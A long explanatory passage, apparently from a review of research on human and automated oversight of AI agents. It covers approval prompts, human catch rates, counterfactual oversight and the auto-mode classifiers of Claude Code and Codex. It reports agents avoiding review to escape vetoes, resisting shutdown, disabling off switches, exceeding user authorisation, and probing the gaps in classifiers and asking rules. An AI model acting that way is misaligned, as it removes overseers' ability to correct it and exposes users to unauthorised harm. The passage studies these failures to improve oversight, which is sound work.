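If the AI always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from the request. A human on version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 from agreeing and refuses. A human on version 2.0 expects an average of +2 and agrees. The four cases are equally likely, so the overall average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair can do better if the AI runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth the risk because it either gains 3 or loses 1. The human on version 1.0 blocks modern code, and the human on version 2.0 allows it. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest possible under these rules.

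The AI can fix this by telling the human which kind of code it has. The human can then approve only the two good combinations, which raises the average to (3 + 5)/4 = 2 when the AI asks every time. This follows from a general result that an AI never loses anything by asking if it can pass on everything it has observed. The result suggests that an approval prompt should include what the agent found out about a command as well as the command itself.

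Partial improvements can have the opposite effect. In a variant of the game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the human can see only the first digit, the best plan is for the AI to ask about both of its possible programs. When the human can see the full number, the AI should run the first program without asking and ask only about the second. The human can now recognise the one disastrous combination of program and version, but only if every request for approval is about the second program. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, while the AI asks less often. Garber and colleagues found similar reversals when they gave the AI less information or let it send slightly more detailed messages.

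The number of approval requests is therefore a poor measure of how well oversight works. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. They also point out that the payoff may not include everything the human cares about, so the plan with the highest payoff may not be the best.

Having several agents adds another reason not to ask. Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents that each control one advertising campaign, under a manager who sometimes errs. Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other's. Each prefers to ask the manager if the other campaign is off. When both are active, asking carries the risk, from each agent's point of view, that the manager will approve only the other campaign, so both launch without asking. This can't happen if the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values,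 but in the example the campaigns share a budget, so their values don't add up that way. A company that tests its agents one at a time could miss the problem.

### The Oversight Game

A working agent makes a long series of decisions, and its reviewer may not be paying attention to all of them. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this with two simultaneous choices at every step. A fixed, already trained agent proposes an action. A control layer around it chooses **play** (go ahead) or **ask**, while the human chooses **trust** or **oversee**. If the control layer asks and the human oversees, the human can allow the action, replace it or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead, so the human cannot override **play**.

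The first theorem gives conditions under which more autonomy for the agent can't hurt the human. It requires the game to be a *Markov potential game*, in which one shared quantity, Φ, rises or falls by exactly as much as a player gains or loses by changing their own policy. The two players' values can then be written as:

Agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's policy

Human's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's policy

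Suppose the agent switches from ask to play in one situation and benefits. The human's policy hasn't changed, so the agent's whole gain must come from an increase in Φ, which also raises the human's value. The human could still lose through the second term in their value, which is theirs alone. Overman and Bayati rule this out with an "ask-burden" assumption that this term never falls when the agent asks less. The assumption would fail for an engineer who learns something useful from the prompts, such as a pattern of strange requests.

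The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward. The theorem then becomes almost trivial, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge, because whatever helps one player helps the other. If the players' rewards differ by private amounts of at most κ per step, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each future step relative to the one before. This guarantee can be very weak. In one of Overman and Bayati's experiments, κ was 0.5 and γ was 0.99, which allows a loss of 200, four times the penalty of 50 for the accident they wanted to prevent.

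The second theorem uses a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions, requests and oversight. If at least one pair of policies is completely safe, then some safe pair needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that pair's penalty by changing only its own policy without making the pair unsafe. This follows almost directly from choosing the safe pair with the lowest penalty. The theorem doesn't establish that training will find that pair.

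Another stable outcome has no oversight at all. The agent always plays and the human always trusts, because asking or overseeing has a downside and changes nothing unless the other side changes too. Neither can improve matters alone, however large the penalty for accidents. An engineer who has stopped reading prompts and an agent that has learned not to send them would be in this position.

### The tool-use experiment

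Overman and Bayati first tried the game in a small grid world, where the agent's usual route crossed three patches of lava. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal and could only replace a move with a random one that avoided the lava. The players learned to ask and oversee on about 28% of steps, and the agent reached its goal safely.

Their main experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user hosting a party asks the assistant to unlock the house for everyone invited by email. The assistant has to work out which emails count as invitations and when the guests' access should end. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a chain of safe and risky steps, and gave each risky step a probability and severity of harm. Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters then learned to play, one as the agent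 and the other as the human.

Across ten training runs, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The model in the human role oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. Average reward on 30 scenarios kept out of training rose from about −20 to +8.4.

These results show that the two models learned to recognise risky steps and to coordinate without exchanging messages. Both had instructions describing when to ask or oversee, and early in training they did so at about 85% of risky steps, so they were unlikely to settle into the outcome with no oversight.

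The experiment doesn't test whether oversight catches errors, because it was designed so that asking and overseeing together always prevented harm. In the party scenario, choosing the guests without oversight carries an 80% chance of a loss of 40, or 32 on average. Asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 3, so a perfect reviewer prevents an average loss of 32 for a total penalty of 6. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of the errors would prevent an average loss of about 4.4 for the same penalty, before counting any wrong vetoes, so the best policy at that step would be not to ask.

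### Agents that misjudge the odds or want something else

If the agent supplies the numbers for the asking rule, overconfidence in an action makes it underestimate the harm that review would prevent and overestimate the veto risk. It is therefore least likely to ask about the actions on which it is most overconfident. Suppose it believes the deletion has a 95% chance of being good, when the true figure is 80%. With the reviewer who blocks 3% of good actions, it expects review to prevent 0.14 of harm and carry a veto risk of 0.29, so it goes ahead without asking. In fact, asking would have gained 0.30.

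The reviewer's error rates are no easier to estimate, and the catch rate can fall as requests pile up. In the deletion example, asking stops being worthwhile if tiredness reduces the catch rate from 13.6% to below 6%. The rule treats each action separately, so it leaves out the way one prompt can reduce the reviewer's attention to the next. A developer should count that loss of attention as a disadvantage of asking.

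A more basic assumption is that the agent's goals match the human's. Suppose training has rewarded the agent for finishing tasks, so that it values a completed deletion at +10 whether or not the files were needed. Every refusal then deprives the agent of that reward, so even a perfectly accurate reviewer gives it no reason to ask. Making the agent more uncertain about which files matter wouldn't help, because the answer doesn't affect its reward. This concern has some experimental support. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments in which language-model agents resisted shutdown to complete a goal, sometimes against explicit instructions.

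Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even an agent that is trying to help could disable its off switch if it has other ways to learn what people want. It could then learn what it needs from those sources and decide for itself.

In the Oversight Game, the fixed agent can't get around the control layer, but oversight still depends on that layer choosing to ask. Having the harness make the choice removes this dependence. The harness still needs a rule for when to ask, though, and an agent trying to avoid review may look for actions the rule doesn't cover. For actions whose worst case is intolerable, a developer should therefore require approval in advance and not let the agent's own estimate waive it.

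## How well people catch errors

Requiring approval for the most dangerous actions helps only if reviewers recognise those actions. The worked examples of veto risk used a catch rate of 13.6% from an Anthropic experiment. Whether to ask a reviewer depends heavily on this rate, so it matters how Anthropic measured it and whether other reviewers do better.

### One dangerous command

A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in what Anthropic describes as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the company changed the text of one permission prompt to a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The change affected only the text, so the dangerous command never ran.

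Just 143 testers refused it, or 13.6%. The classifier that checks commands in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other let through, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

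If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, well below their overall rate, so those commands were apparently harder for people too. A person who reviews whatever an automatic check lets through may add less protection than their overall catch rate suggests.

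Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have got that far because they read less from the start. Even the early rate is lower than that of the simulated reviewer in Turan's study, which began with perfect reliability and never fell below 20%, so Turan's assumptions now look optimistic.

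The 13.6% figure may not apply to people in general. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer protecting a company's database. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the study, so their wrong-veto rates there are unknown.

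Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is consistent with the experiment, but users had chosen their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do different work from those who use auto mode.

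### What an approval rate can show

Attentive and inattentive users could both produce the 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, so the rate alone isn't evidence of inattention. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 commands deserve refusal. A reviewer who reads everything and never errs refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 commands at random, without reading any, also approves 97% but stops only about one of the bad ones. If only one command in 1,000 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and a 97% rate would mean too many refusals.

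Nobody knows how many of the real commands were bad, so the rate can't distinguish between these cases. Experimenters can tell them apart by planting commands for which they know the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that organisations use them to check whether reviewers are still alert. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into x-rays of passengers' bags.

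The 39% rejection rate for plans has the same limitation. It shows that users are willing to reject plans, but nobody deliberately included bad plans to test whether users reject the right ones.

### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In the other four, the researchers had planted errors in the finished code. The supplied tests failed in two of these tasks but passed in the other two, and the researchers call an error that passes the tests a silent defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the supplied tests covered only basic functionality.

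Participants readily noticed the errors that made tests fail, but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Laziness doesn't explain most of these failures. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got towards a check of this kind:

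| What participants did | Tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. The largest drop is between the first and second rows. Many participants reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work, which felt like verification but could not have exposed the error. In five tasks, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen.

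The share of silent defects fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Success rates varied even more by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average would change with a different set of tasks.

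A visible failure may also make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. A single success could plausibly restore misplaced trust, but those 11 tasks came from only six people. Over the whole study, participants did about as well on silent defects before seeing a visible failure (39%) as after it (40%).

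### Checking a long record

A programmer can test code, but a user who asks an agent to research something on the web often has to retrace its steps to check the answer. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, examined this in three studies of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research prototype. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

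In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as people do when they leave an agent to work in the background. Participants working with the agent got a pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, a list of tuna recipes wrong in five of ten, and the savings from annual aquarium passes wrong in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Everyone could read the log, but participants found it long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

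The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short account linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes that mistake easy because a sensible sequence of steps can still include one that went wrong.

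For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full log and compared this display with the ordinary one. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. Judging by the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When they did catch an error, it took them about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

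The checklist may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete received a green tick. A summary of the agent's account can save the reviewer time, but it also repeats the agent's mistakes in a more convincing form.

### How experienced developers review

People in experiments may not behave as they do at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Much of this work came before the agent started. Developers set limits on what it could touch, drafted plans with it and divided large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work, and did most of their checking afterwards. Many relied on four shortcuts:

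- treating the agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it did
- treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything odd
- trusting the agent on subjects they did not know well.

One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another developer insisted on understanding and approving each line, because colleagues would rely on the developer's knowledge when deciding how to combine the code with other systems.

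Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work, and they probably are for a small task with thorough tests. But they failed in the experiments, where passing tests misled the Python programmers and reasonable-looking steps misled the users of Magentic-UI. The first shortcut also makes the high rejection rate for plans less reassuring, because users who have examined the plan carefully may feel less need to examine the work.

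The interviews show which shortcuts developers use but not how often those shortcuts let errors through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Current agents can work for much longer, which leaves more to review at the end.

### Why reviewers miss errors

People miss AI errors partly because of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 80% to 20%, and even for very experienced readers the share fell from 82% to 46%. Errors were far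 more common than in real products, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary screening.

People can also be misled when a machine fails to flag a problem. Sánchez also describes a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI failed to mark was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. Passing tests may similarly lead a programmer to think there are no bugs left to find.

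In another experiment, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. Reminding people that advice comes from an AI may therefore do little to keep them from following it when it is wrong.

Loss of vigilance is a separate problem. People can decide quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that routine decisions encourage the quick kind. Someone who has approved 40 harmless commands has little reason to read the next one slowly, and people don't easily switch to careful thought mid-task.

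Rarity alone can't explain poor review. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how screening radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. They still find most of the cancers.

Even an alert reviewer may lack the context to judge what they see, like the engineer whose prompt shows only the name of a directory to delete. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they only superficially understood code they had not written, and that each correction by the agent could mean rereading everything. In the aquarium task, a user who saw only the total could not tell that one of the prices behind it was a guess.

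### The irony of automation

Reviewers can recover their attention by taking a break, but lost skill is harder to restore. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. When a machine takes over routine work, its operators lose the practice that kept them skilled and aware of what is going on. The designers still expect them to step in when the machine fails, which is when they need those skills most.

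Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents now have this effect on their users. They first argue that an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can follow, so users start to approve by habit. The Anthropic experiment and the interviews with developers support this part of the argument well.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who hand over their work to AI lose the ability to judge it. The best evidence is a study, described by Sánchez, of 19 experienced doctors performing colonoscopies in Poland. It compared examinations they performed *without* AI in the three months before and after their clinics introduced it. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is worrying, but the study had no control group, so a change in patients or a seasonal pattern could have contributed.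 Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is much less direct evidence about people's ability to supervise one.

They then claim that less skilled users rely more on shortcuts and miss more errors. The results for beginners and advanced programmers fit this, as does the tendency of experienced developers to trust agents on unfamiliar subjects. But frequent users in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues did no worse than others, which is evidence against the idea that using agents quickly erodes people's ability to supervise them. The study had 36 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also could not follow anyone for years, and the loss may take that long.

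Finally, Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers may treat careless approvals as evidence of success and train future agents on them. They present this feedback loop as a possibility, not as something observed from start to finish.

They also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a long plan that the user has to keep in mind. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't rule out learning. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Practice probably contributed to the improvement, as did suspicion. One participant said the results had suggested there might be a trap.

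Mitchell and colleagues accept that better interfaces are necessary, but argue that better tools alone won't solve the problem, because people often fail to engage with explanations, and explanations can create unjustified trust. The final Magentic-UI study is an example of this. Mitchell and colleagues think organisations must also provide breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the work without AI.

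### Radiologists who did better with AI

The strongest evidence against general pessimism about people working with AI comes from Swedish breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*). The software also marked suspicious areas in the images.

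Doctors later counted the cancers that were found between screenings, or within two years of the last one. Radiologists using AI had found 338 of 420 cancers at screening (80.5%), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) for those working without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the radiologists using AI did not find more cancers by flagging a larger share of healthy women. The AI also reduced their reading work by 44%.

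The trial's main measure was the number of cancers that screening missed, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse on this measure, but does not show that it was better.

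These results are compatible with the experiments in which AI misled radiologists. The Swedish trial measured how many cancers radiologists and AI found together, not how often radiologists corrected the AI. Suppose an AI marks 90% of cancers, and radiologists find 85% of the marked ones but only 39% of the rest. They would find 80% overall, more than the 74% found without AI in the trial. A team can therefore do well even when its human members rarely catch the AI's mistakes, as long as the AI makes few of them.

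Several conditions in the trial also differed from those of an engineer approving commands:

- **Training.** The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced at this exact task. The developers of the AI had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations.
- **A defined task.** Each reader had to decide whether an image showed signs of cancer. A mark on the image told them where to look, and they could check it directly.
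- **Outcome data.** Two years of follow-up revealed many of the cancers that screening had missed. An engineer usually learns of a false approval only if something breaks.
- **A separate job.** Reading the image was the radiologist's work, not an interruption to some other task.

The trial can't show which of these mattered most, because it did not vary them. It also used one AI system and one type of mammography device in one country. But other medical studies suggest that it matters whether answers are easy to check. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance, although GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, but has to repeat much of the reasoning to check a diagnosis.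 This hypothesis still needs testing, but approving a long plan or a large change to a program resembles checking a diagnosis more than checking a spot.

General training about AI may be less useful than training in the task. In another trial, of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those given advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given ordinary advice. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

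### A contested case

Without outcome data and a record of what reviewers saw, it can be impossible to tell whether human review failed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) says that a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime. The deaths are well documented, but the roles of AI and its human reviewers are still disputed.

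Bloomberg reported that Maven, a military targeting system made by Palantir, had recommended the site. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan (2026) relayed those claims under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which goes well beyond them. The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

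David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, it is unclear what that person knew or how carefully they checked. Newsweek also reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Judging the quality of review from that pace would require knowing how many people examined the targets, how long they spent on each and whether they had begun before the war.

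## Handing most reviews to models and written rules

People who approve hundreds of requests miss many of the dangerous ones, and the agent has to wait for every answer. Developers therefore increasingly send people only a small share of requests and leave the rest to a model or to rules written in advance. The Blocker in the Atari experiments was an early version of this, except that the person stopped reviewing once it took over.

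### The counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 experiments on learning from human comparisons, proposed an arrangement in which the person never leaves completely. Christiano calls it a "human in the counterfactual loop" and sets it out in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. (Arbital was a website that explained topics in mathematics and AI alignment.) The idea attracted some early funding: Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for a project on it. Each time the system needs a human judgement, it does the following:

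1. It predicts what the person would answer if asked.
2. It acts on the prediction at once.
3. It makes a random draw to decide whether to ask the person, with a very small probability, such as 0.001%.
4. If the draw selects the case, the person studies it for as long as necessary and gives an answer, which the system uses to improve its predictions.

A system that makes a million decisions a day would send the person about ten of them. Reviewing all million at 30 seconds each would take more than 8,000 hours, but a person with only ten cases can spend most of an hour on each. The system still acts within seconds, because it waits only for its own prediction. It also learns to predict what the person would conclude after careful thought, which may be better than what they would say in a hurry. Christiano points out that a committee or a whole electorate could judge the cases instead, since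 the answer can arrive long after the decision.

That delay also means an action has usually taken effect by the time the person objects, so they are an oracle and not a gatekeeper, even when the question is whether to allow the action.

The draw has to be random because a system can do well on the cases its developers chose for training and badly on the ones it meets later. If any decision might become a training case, and the system can't tell which, then the checked cases are a fair sample of all its decisions. Christiano argues in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that a system that behaves well on the checked cases must then behave well on the rest. This is true of its average behaviour, but a small sample can easily miss rare mistakes. If the system could predict the draw, even the average would be unreliable, because the system could behave well only on the cases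 that would be checked.

### When the prediction is wrong

With a perfect predictor, the system would fail only where the person would have failed too. An imperfect predictor adds its own mistakes, which random checks correct slowly. In Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano considers a system that receives feedback on 1% of its decisions. On average, it makes 99 bad decisions before one is corrected. With feedback on only 0.001%, it makes about 100,000.

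Mistakes in rare situations take longest to find. Suppose the predictor misjudges one decision in 10,000. A system that makes a million decisions a day gets 100 of them wrong, but the person comes across a mistake only about every 1,000 days. This may be acceptable for small, refundable purchases. It doesn't protect against deleting a customer database, because the first mistake does the damage. Christiano considers this the biggest reason to consult people fairly often, and suggests directing their attention to the cases most likely to be surprising. Similarly, the agent designed by Plaut and colleagues asks for help in unfamiliar situations, but it needs a reliable measure of unfamiliarity.

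Yudkowsky (2015), another AI safety researcher, replied to Christiano that a prediction has to be accurate, not just reasonable. Suppose there are ten barrels that only the person can see into. The first nine hold red balls, and the person calls each one red. The system predicts that the person will call the tenth red too, but it holds white balls. The prediction is reasonable given the evidence, but obviously wrong to the person. People most want a human in the loop for novel cases like the tenth barrel.

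Yudkowsky also worried about small omissions that add up. Suppose an engineer raises an important concern about one request in a hundred. "No objection" is the best guess for each request and is right 99% of the time, but a system that always guesses it will never raise the concern. A better predictor could detect that the concern was overdue, though Yudkowsky doubted that a system with partial knowledge of people could do this. The person's answers may also change, because someone who sees one request in thousands doesn't know what happened in between.

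*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model can predict what people would permit. The researchers asked 205 people about hypothetical requests from an assistant for personal data, such as tax details or private messages. A language model then predicted each answer from the person's other answers and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, but it granted 15% of the requests the person had refused. On the quarter of requests where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time. A cautious developer could automate that quarter, but the assistant would still have to ask the user about the rest.

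Without any earlier answers from the person, accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than approving everything, which would have scored 69% because participants allowed most requests. Wu and colleagues also kept only the answers "always share" and "never share" for this test, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

### How auto mode decides

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode works mainly from written criteria, not from a record of how each user has answered before. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the version that the company released in March 2026:

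1. Fixed rules settle the simplest cases. The agent can read and search files freely, and can run commands that match a user's narrow allow rules.
2. The agent can edit files inside the project, because version control lets the user see and undo the changes.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, which answers with a single yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking.
4. If the filter flags an action, the classifier looks at the same material again, but reasons about it before deciding.
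5. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. Repeated blocks bring back the user.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When the company put both kinds of text back, the classifier did worse at catching actions that users had not authorised. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

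If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up, because the text that would show this has been removed.

Auto mode also differs from Christiano's scheme in when it consults the person. It prompts the user after three blocks in a row, which lets them correct a classifier that is too strict. If the classifier is too lenient, no prompt appears, and the user finds out only if something breaks. Showing the user a random sample of allowed actions would give them some chance of noticing.

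### Error rates at each stage

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. It used the first, 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, to measure how often the classifier blocks harmless work. The second was 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the third was 1,000 invented attempts to send sensitive data outside the company.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 calls) | Unauthorised actions missed (52 cases) | Invented data leaks missed (1,000 cases) |
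|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then second check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but more than doubles the misses. Developers accept this kind of tradeoff because people switch off a safeguard that interrupts them too often. OpenAI has a model review every pull request in the company, and gives the same reason for setting it to raise fewer false alarms even though it then catches somewhat fewer errors.

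In the directory deletion example, an inattentive human reviewer raised the average value from 4 to 4.30. A reviewer with the full classifier's error rates would raise it to about 7.3, and one with the error rates of the fast filter alone would raise it to about 7.1. The fast filter blocks more readily, so it would be the better reviewer for the most destructive actions, where a bad deletion loses more than about 31 instead of the 20 assumed in the example. Both estimates are probably too high, because a classifier that blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions is likely to block a larger share of harmless deletions. On the other hand, a wrong veto loses less than the example assumes if the agent finds another way to do the job.

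A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases is about nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier caught most of these actions, but the sample is too small to show whether it misses one in ten or three in ten. The sample also includes only actions that somebody noticed, because Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Anthropic tuned the fast filter on these same cases, so the 6.6% is probably optimistic. It has also changed the classifier since March, and the current version may do better or worse.

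### How far consent reaches

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that the command would delete something or overwrite shared work, but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. One user had said "Clean up the PR" without mentioning a force-push, which can overwrite other people's changes. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier in the session.

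A classifier can often recognise a destructive command from its text, but whether the user consented to it depends on what they meant by a few casual words. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own computer, while the agent may also delete the ones colleagues use. The request authorises some deletion, so the classifier has to judge how much. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it found did more harm than good.

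A user at an approval prompt doesn't face this problem in the same form, because they know what they meant and give permission by pressing "approve". The classifier can only infer permission, but it reads every command, which a user may not do.

By November 2026, Anthropic had made the rules for consent much stricter. To clear a blocked action, a user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't count as approval unless the user also names the branch. Each approval covers one action unless the user says otherwise. An instruction such as "don't push" stays in force until the user withdraws it. But the classifier rereads these instructions from the conversation each time, and the software shortens long conversations, so an old instruction can disappear. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule to anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

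### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions also favours the classifier. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and Anthropic counted 7 or more as serious, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

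The way sessions are flagged could also produce such a gap, apart from users choosing their own mode. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of which involve serious harm, so the modes are equally safe. If the safety systems flag 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode. This could happen if a blocked attempt is itself a reason to flag a session, because auto mode would then add many flagged sessions in which nothing bad took place. Counts of serious harm per thousand sessions in each mode, flagged or not, would show whether flagging produced the gap. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

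### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can edit files in permitted folders and run local commands but can't reach the internet. When it wants to do something outside those limits, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the result with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

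| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
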